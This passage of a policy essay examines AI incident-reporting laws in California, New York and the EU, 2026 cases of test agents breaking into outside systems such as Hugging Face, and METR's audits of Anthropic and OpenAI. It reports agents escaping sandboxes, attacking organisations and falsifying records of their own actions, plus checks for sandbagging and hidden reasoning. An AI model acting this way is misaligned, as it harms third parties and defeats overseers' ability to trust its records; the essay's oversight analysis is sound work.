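The EU also has the widest rule on misleading answers. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine when a developer intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request. Because the rule covers "incomplete" information, it can apply to a company that selectively leaves facts out of its reply. In California, a half-truth may well count as misleading, but a company that says nothing has made no statement, so the state would have to show that the company owed a report.

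### Who could catch a false report

California's emergency office must review the incident reports that developers send it, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect their logs or test their models. The attorney general can investigate and sue. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years, which preserves some evidence for the attorney general.

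Some of the people most likely to notice a falsehood in an incident report can't read it. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, that company would know a lot about what happened, but it couldn't check the developer's report against its own records. The legislature's reason was that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety. That is a fair reason to withhold technical details but a weak one to withhold a developer's name.

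Developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In California they may choose any reasonable schedule, while in New York the state has to agree to it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a reporting duty depends on a company having done an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company can reduce what it has to report by looking less hard. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring developers to describe in their published framework how they assess internal use, and to follow that framework.

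New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services and charging the large developers for the office's costs. The office can write rules, including ones that require more information after an incident, so it could become a better checker than California's. But the act doesn't expressly let it inspect a lab or test a model. The office's own fines for false information, $1,000 a day, apply to a registration form that lists a developer's owners and contacts.

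The European Commission has the strongest powers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. It can therefore check some of a developer's answers by testing the model, which neither state office can do under its own law, but it will still struggle to ask about an incident that nobody has mentioned.

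Mandatory publication lets anyone compare a company's safety framework with its safety reports and look for contradictions. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says it believes it complied. Part of the dispute concerned a statement in the model's safety report, which OpenAI says was only meant as a clarification. The allegation remains unproven, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

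### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at several developers entered outside organisations' systems. The most serious known case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios) give most of the dates.

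| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about suspicious activity, and on-call staff decide the test can continue |
| July 8–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data |
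| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The victim disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI then owned up within about a day of finding the evidence. That speed counts in the company's favour, but by then a week had passed since the attack ended, and nearly two months since the first warning. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

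The delay exposes a weakness in all three laws, which is that their deadlines depend on what the developer knows. California gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers an incident, and the EU gives it five days from when it becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer with poor monitoring therefore gets more time, and one with no monitoring may never have to report. New York's wording is slightly better because the deadline can start running before the company reaches a formal conclusion, but someone at the company still has to learn the facts.

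Other incidents came to light in the following weeks:

- **OpenAI.** On July 20 it disclosed that an unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts. Its August report added that the agents in the Hugging Face case had also reached a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account at another service.
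- **OpenAI again.** In the autumn Reuters tied the company to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI had not disclosed it.
- **Anthropic.** At the end of July it announced that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. By September 9 it had disclosed a fourth incident.
- **Meta and Google.** Meta disclosed an incident in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered other companies' systems, as the Indian Express reported.

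Congressman Casar had reason to ask whether three was Anthropic's full count, since the number later grew, although the company may have discovered the additional incidents later rather than withheld them. KQED warned in July that silence from Google, Meta and others didn't mean they had nothing to disclose. Two of the companies it named had confirmed incidents by the end of September.

### Was a legal report due?

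None of the breakouts disclosed that summer triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". New York's law was not yet in force.

Arnold and Llerena reached a more hesitant conclusion in July. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm on a scale that nobody had suffered, so only the fourth, deception, could apply. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and that the exception for tests arguably didn't apply because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. (KQED disagrees, saying the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.)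 The hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the attack caused no injuries and limited financial damage.

The case for deception has since become stronger. Forlini reports that outside investigators given access by OpenAI found that the agents had worked to falsify records of their own actions. The investigators' analysis came out 16 days after Snow's testimony, so the state gave its view before some of the most relevant evidence was public. The analysis may not change whether the incident was reportable, because the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scoring system and the law still requires a catastrophic risk. The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

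OpenAI did notify the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to an earlier Euractiv story linked in the outlet's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If the code's five-day limit applied and OpenAI first knew on July 20, the report was due around July 25. Filing it need not have hurt the company's legal position, since the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

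The difference comes from the definitions. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches in themselves, while California generally requires a report only after death, injury or enormous damage, when the public would know about the incident anyway. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of surprising behaviour, dangerous new capabilities and security failures before anyone is hurt, including in models a company hasn't released. They would also give regulators the power to investigate. A broader duty would produce more reports about minor events, and an office with few technical staff could miss the important ones. To limit this, Arnold and Llerena would allow slower, periodic reports for incidents that need no emergency response, which seems sensible.

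OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law. Its leadership had opposed SB 1047, an earlier, stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The change of position could serve the company's own interests. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that admits an accident attracts scrutiny that a silent competitor avoids, so a developer that is open about accidents benefits when every company has to disclose them.

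### The official inquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Even if OpenAI did not have to report the incident to the state, he can examine other questions under SB 53, including whether the company followed its own framework and described its compliance accurately. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Members of Congress also demanded records, but Mission Local reports that they got little.

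At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The transparency law had been in effect for seven months by then. Her statement does not prove that anyone violated it.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, didn't name the companies. By October 9 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the case the AI Act's first enforcement test.

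*彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese report, gives the fullest account of the exchange. The Commission sent formal requests after it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Each company received two requests and answered both, the second by November 24. In the second, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. A Commission spokesman declined to make the numbers public. If the companies had reported every incident, the Commission should already have been able to count them, so its question about the number of incidents suggests either gaps in the reports or doubt about which incidents the companies had to report.

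Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of December 6, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had not found either company in breach or fined either one.

The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to those activities. An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission wouldn't enforce the rules at the test stage, but argued that they can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures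 of risk assessment. Scannell's reading fits the exemption's wording better, but it would leave the EU with little authority over models during development and testing, when, judging by the evidence from 2026, they can already do damage outside the company.

Even a failed case would have given the Commission written answers from both companies, and a false answer could lead to a separate fine. This is an advantage over a voluntary statement, and it doesn't depend on proving that the original incident broke the law.

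### Why a company can rewrite its own rules

A large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its published framework. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, from cybersecurity to the use of outside evaluators, but it doesn't say how strict the rules on any of them must be. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval. Because developers write the rules they can be penalized for breaking, a cautious lawyer has good reason to recommend vague ones.

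In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral promise to pause. Earlier versions of its framework had said it would hold back a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections. This is a serious argument, and a rule that bound every developer would address this concern better than one company's promise. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and people could rely on it only until the company changed its mind.

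According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter controls on AI, found in its latest safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

SB 53 makes such a change easier to see, because the company has to publish it with reasons, and a materially false reason could break the law. The attorney general could have sued if Anthropic had kept the promise in its framework and ignored it, but Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, which left nothing to enforce. The EU is in a somewhat better position because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk comes from the AI Act itself, so a developer can't remove it by editing a framework. But that duty doesn't require a developer to pause.

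### What a stock listing adds

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States face older and harsher disclosure rules. They must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part, the prospectus, describes the business, its finances, important legal proceedings and the main risks to investors. SEC staff review the filing and ask questions, but they don't certify that it is true.

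Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 creates pressure to be accurate by letting people who bought the shares sue if the filing contained a material falsehood or left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. The company has almost no defence. Its directors, the banks that underwrite the sale and the executives who sign the filing, who must include the chief executive, can also be liable. These people and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what the filing said.

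SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalize the company, so section 11 is the first of these rules to put a chief executive's own money at risk. It also gives directors a reason to question what the officers tell them, which Delaware law mostly doesn't. The banks have the same reason, and they have a lot to lose and no loyalty to the chief executive.

A prospectus for Anthropic or OpenAI has to cover the 2026 incidents if they would matter to investors, and it can't safely present them as hypothetical. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that treated a security problem as a future possibility when the company allegedly knew it had already happened. A developer that warned its agents "could" enter other companies' systems, after they had done so, would risk the same claim. Opinions such as "we believe the risk is very low"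 are harder to challenge, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis, such as that nobody had run the tests a reader would expect.

These duties protect investors, and a danger to the public may not matter much to them. If a false safety claim never affects the share price, shareholders have no loss to sue over. Companies also protect themselves with long lists of general warnings. A warning that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm is true of every frontier developer, so readers can't use it to learn which one has weaker safeguards. Lawsuits tend to follow a sharp fall in the share price, which may come only after a safety failure has caused harm. But if a case survives early attempts to dismiss it, the investors' lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath.

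## How much can outside auditors verify today?

If the developer agrees, an outside auditor can read its internal documents while the model is still in use, whereas investors' lawyers usually see a company's internal documents only after a loss and a lawsuit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports this way since 2025. It also publishes a good deal about its methods, so readers can mostly tell what it checked and what it took on trust.

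### The October 2025 review

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They described the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, arguing that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

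METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how outsiders tested that argument. On August 20 Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft and the redacted version it planned to publish. Having both let METR check whether the redactions hid trade secrets or embarrassing results, which the public could not do. METR judged the redactions small and justified. Anthropic also gave METR an internal review by its own staff, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

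To find out what the files might leave out, METR used an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that had to be true for its analysis to hold. It asked Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each one and to explain briefly. The assumptions included these:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on tests of dangerous abilities.
- The company had never seen the model, or an earlier checkpoint, underperform on purpose, and it had been running checks that should have caught this.
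- Training had not directly rewarded the model for writing reasoning that people would approve of.
- METR's access was good enough to bring out abilities about as strong as any the company had seen itself.
- Anthropic was holding back nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

The last item, a developer's written confirmation that nothing essential is missing, is a good defence against selective silence. Keeping quiet about an essential fact isn't a lie in itself, but it makes the written confirmation false.

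Still, every answer was the company's own assertion, and METR could not publish any of them. METR had faced a similar limit with OpenAI when it used an earlier checklist for GPT-5. Sato, a METR staff member, said the redactions included details and specific wording of that checklist, but that none of them affected METR's conclusions. False answers are harder to expose when they are private, because a former employee who knows that an answer is false may never learn that the company gave it.

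METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. If a manager had distorted an answer, these employees might contradict it. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence. If one in five of the employees METR might interview knew that an answer was false and would say so, a single interview would catch it 20 per cent of the time, and ten would catch it nearly 90 per cent of the time.

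METR had also asked Anthropic to let staff read the answers, so that anyone could spot a mistake. Nobody who has read the answers can take part in a blind interview, but holding the interviews first would solve this problem.

METR could not directly verify some of the evidence. Anthropic's case relied partly on Opus 4 being a modest step up from earlier models, whose behaviour people already knew. To support this, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which is the computing power that a fixed set of training methods would have needed to reach the same performance. Anthropic explained some of its method when METR asked, but METR could not directly verify the numbers. Anthropic redacted the estimate from the public version, and METR said this was one of the only redactions that affected its assessment. The public therefore had to trust METR's judgement that the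 figure supported the argument, even though METR had taken the figure itself on Anthropic's word.

METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of sabotage-related non-compliance with its framework. METR included this reply but didn't say whether it had checked it.

### How a follow-up question corrected an answer

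METR asked how much pressure training had put on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning.

Anthropic first indicated in its checklist answers that the pressure had been negligible. METR asked for more detail about its extent. Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR later said that its questions had helped the company notice miscommunication among its staff about the training methods. Anthropic later described in the public system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 how it had addressed such pressure in three of its models.

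The correction affected one of the report's main claims, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning. METR thought a model under this kind of pressure might act on a bad motive without putting it into words, and it kept this as a significant objection in the published review. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, largely because of the model's limited abilities, and agreed that the overall risk was low.

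The episode is probably the best evidence so far that light-touch auditing can work. A request for detail led Anthropic to check what had happened in training, and its first answer turned out to be wrong. But Anthropic did the checking itself, and METR describes no access to training records that would have exposed a false answer. A developer that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated "negligible" and attached some plausible figures. When METR released the review, it acknowledged that it had had to assume good faith on many points and that its current practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the process.

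A nondisclosure agreement also gave Anthropic the right to review the text before publication. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR considered the condition reasonable given how sensitive the material was. The two sides understood that Anthropic would check for leaks, not approve METR's conclusions, but METR describes that understanding as informal.

The company had dealt with many of METR's criticisms by then. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine. The changes improved the risk report, but they also meant readers saw a better document than the one METR first received.

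### The reviews of early 2026

In 2026, METR began publishing two reviews of each report, one of the text the company submitted and one of the corrected text. It tells readers to rely on the review of the original. The company can still correct its mistakes, but they remain visible in the first review.

The first pair came in March and covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic kept out of the public version. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It had noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. It also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use is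 valuable because Anthropic can't easily shape it, but it exists only after a release, so there is none for a model that stays inside the company.

In May METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. It thought Anthropic's conclusion was right but the evidence for it was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey about the model, and METR found that the survey summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. One miscounted reply can matter in a small survey, and it would be hard to find from the summary alone.

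These reviews all start from the developer's own case, which METR then criticises. In the Frontier Risk Report, published the same month, METR made its own assessment. It examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally from February 16 to March 16. The companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and see non-public evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

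The rules on publication were clearer than in 2025. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public report, but it had no editorial control, according to METR posts copied in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

METR also put a redaction statement at the top of its report, saying that, except where noted, no company had withheld anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this statement, so they have to trust METR, which had seen the material, but they no longer have to trust four companies about what is missing. The arrangement works only for developers who agree to take part, and a company with something serious to hide would have good reason to refuse.

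### The terms at OpenAI

Anthropic's risk reports were routine documents. Outside investigators faced a harder test after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because the investigators arrived while the company was still working out what had happened.

Just before the work began, METR published its view of what such an investigation needs. Readers can compare The Decoder's summary of that view with the terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

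| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model mainly responsible |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI selected and supplied |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search training data for similar behaviour | None, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
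| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits |

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Following its usual policy, METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate. METR needed the models to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process).

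Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to July 13. METR gives the agreed period as June 26 to July 13, but says nearly everything it read dated from July 7 or later. Both periods leave out the first warning signs in late May and the agents' further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

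The choice of questions mattered at least as much as the dates because, in effect, it let the investigators examine what the agents had done but not how people at OpenAI had handled it. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of them, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how good its own inquiry was or how it planned to prevent a repeat.

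OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others, marking where it did so. METR stated that OpenAI made no other redactions important to the report's conclusions, apart from those noted in the text.

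### When the records themselves are unreliable

AI agents, as well as the companies that run them, can tamper with the evidence auditors rely on. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of its collection, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases it noticed were small experiments, but it couldn't rule out larger ones that were harder to spot. Many transcripts also had small gaps, and the collection didn't include all of the agents' communication.

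The selection of transcripts improved during the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this left gaps, the company added nearly 1,200 more, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used their main message board. Outsiders can assess a simple rule much more easily than a judgement about which files are relevant, although OpenAI still ran the search.

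Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, mostly running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR warns that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and that their work was hard to spot-check. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident and accounted for about a tenth of the transcripts in the larger collection. METR reported no sign that it had deliberately covered for the other models, but auditors would prefer not to rely on a model that was involved in the incident they are investigating.

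Every employee at OpenAI could have been perfectly honest, and the logs would still have been wrong in places.

### Was the investigation independent?

Critics called the team too small and the scope too narrow. Some argued that "independent" was the wrong word because OpenAI set the questions, held the data, could redact the result and could decline to invite METR next time. One critic wanted auditors to have powers like those of air accident investigators, granted by law if necessary.

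OpenAI gave reasons for several of the limits. It said it chose June 26 as the start date because a model first gained administrator access that day to the system through which the agents later communicated. It chose July 13 as the end date because, it said, that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account support the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. OpenAI also said it had shut its own researchers out of the internal model after the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

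The investigators praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and for inviting them back twice when their data proved incomplete. But they also admitted that, while drafting, they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during editing and redaction. They also changed emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but stood by their substantive conclusions.

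METR deserves credit for that admission, which is also the strongest evidence for the critics. METR can tell readers that no important fact is missing, but it can't easily identify which sentences it would have worded more sharply if it had not needed OpenAI's goodwill.

METR's investigation counted roughly 700 OpenAI agents in the attack on Hugging Face, a number that OpenAI's own report left out, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the figure and called the incident a "warning shot". An investigation meant only to reassure people would probably not have published that count.

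### Closer access to Anthropic

Anthropic made another correction that summer while working with METR, this time before METR had read anything. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that its search of about 141,000 test runs had missed. The set contained the fourth of its break-in incidents, from January. A wider search followed, covering 481 million transcripts, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that it found nothing else as serious. This supports the innocent explanation for why the count grew. The August discovery also suggests that a company checks its files more carefully when an outsider is about to read them.

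Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR staff members got company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

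METR's next review came out five days later, but the work had begun under the old terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and they called their own work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any of the text but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication review.

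METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. But it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If the models are safe mainly because they aren't yet capable enough to do much damage, METR's conclusion will stop holding as they improve.

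More access would not fix all of this. Writing in a personal capacity shortly after her work at OpenAI, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Companies rarely make structured claims about loss of control that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor can establish that a company ran an alignment test and reported the score correctly, but may know no more than the company does about the scientific question of whether a good score means that the model is safe or that training taught it to pass such tests.

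### Deeper audits and heavier redactions

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much closer look at how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

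In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had blacked out relatively little. As auditors look deeper, more of what they find would help a competitor, so the public may well be left with less evidence to examine. METR's table at least shows readers the size of the gap, but they have to trust METR for most of the reasoning.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

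Anthropic may have expressed more uncertainty in the private version of the August report than in the public one. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary on the assessment, Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, he says, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

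Brinsa also reports that Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which makes the public sentence defensible. But a reader would probably not have guessed how close the figure was, and only somebody with both versions could point this out.

Some critics doubt that closer access makes METR a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Staffing is clearly a problem, since six people can't personally read much of a record of hundreds of millions of transcripts. Revocation is also a fair worry, though ending the arrangement after a critical report would look bad, and Anthropic has publicized the arrangement enough that people would notice.

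### How far up the assurance scale these audits reach

Brundage and colleagues rated a METR sabotage review AAL-1. The other placements below come from applying their definitions to what METR and the companies have published about each engagement.

| Engagement | Closest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | AAL-1 | METR read internal documents and questioned staff, but relied on representations about training |
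| Sabotage review, March 2026 | AAL-1 | METR had the unredacted report and its own measurements of the model |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | AAL-1 | METR found an error in the evidence, but on a single topic and from material Anthropic supplied |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | AAL-1 at each company | METR tested internal models itself, but the companies supplied the non-public evidence |
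| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 evidence | Investigators read raw transcripts and spoke to nine researchers, but had six days and a fixed list of questions |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Below AAL-1 | METR relied on one company document |
| Research acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Approaching AAL-2 | METR saw extensive internal data, but published three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, and AAL-2 takes months |

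The OpenAI work fits the scale least well, because the investigators were reconstructing an event and had no general claim about safety to test. They had better evidence of what the agents did than most AAL-1 auditors would have. Their work provides no assurance about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, because they had agreed not to examine that question.

A team with employee-like access could probably reach AAL-2 if it stayed for months, reran some of Anthropic's own tests, confirmed that the model it examined was the one in use, and sampled the computing records. It could then check an effective compute estimate against those records, or check the training settings for pressure on the chain of thought, without asking Anthropic to investigate itself. But AAL-2 still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors. Employee-like access covers the files on the company's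 ordinary systems, and a manager determined to hide a training run would keep its records somewhere else.

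## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. In many industries the auditor's position is weaker still, because the company being audited also pays the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists financial accounting, food safety, timber and carbon offsets among these markets. An auditor who wants the contract renewed can please the client without lying, by accepting a vague answer, testing a little less, or choosing the milder of two defensible phrases.

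Refusing developers' fees solves only part of the problem, because an auditor still needs access, which may matter more to a research nonprofit than a fee. METR takes no payment from developers, but its investigators at OpenAI admitted that concern about future access had affected some of their judgement calls.

Most of the evidence on this conflict of interest is only suggestive. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. Investors paid one agency, and the rated companies paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. That looks like leniency by the company-paid agency, but other explanations are possible. A randomised trial in India gives much stronger evidence.

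### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. In the part of the system that the trial covered, each plant hired a private auditor, who visited three times, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

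In practice, nobody trusted the reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. The gap implies that many auditors skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that began in 2009 and covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. A lottery put 233 plants under new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

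- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced, typically about ten days later, and repeated a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

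The researchers also ran repeat readings at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93 per cent of those plants, but the repeat readings were above the limit at 59 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

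Under the new rules that figure fell by roughly 80 per cent, to about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement can't have come only from better firms joining the trial.

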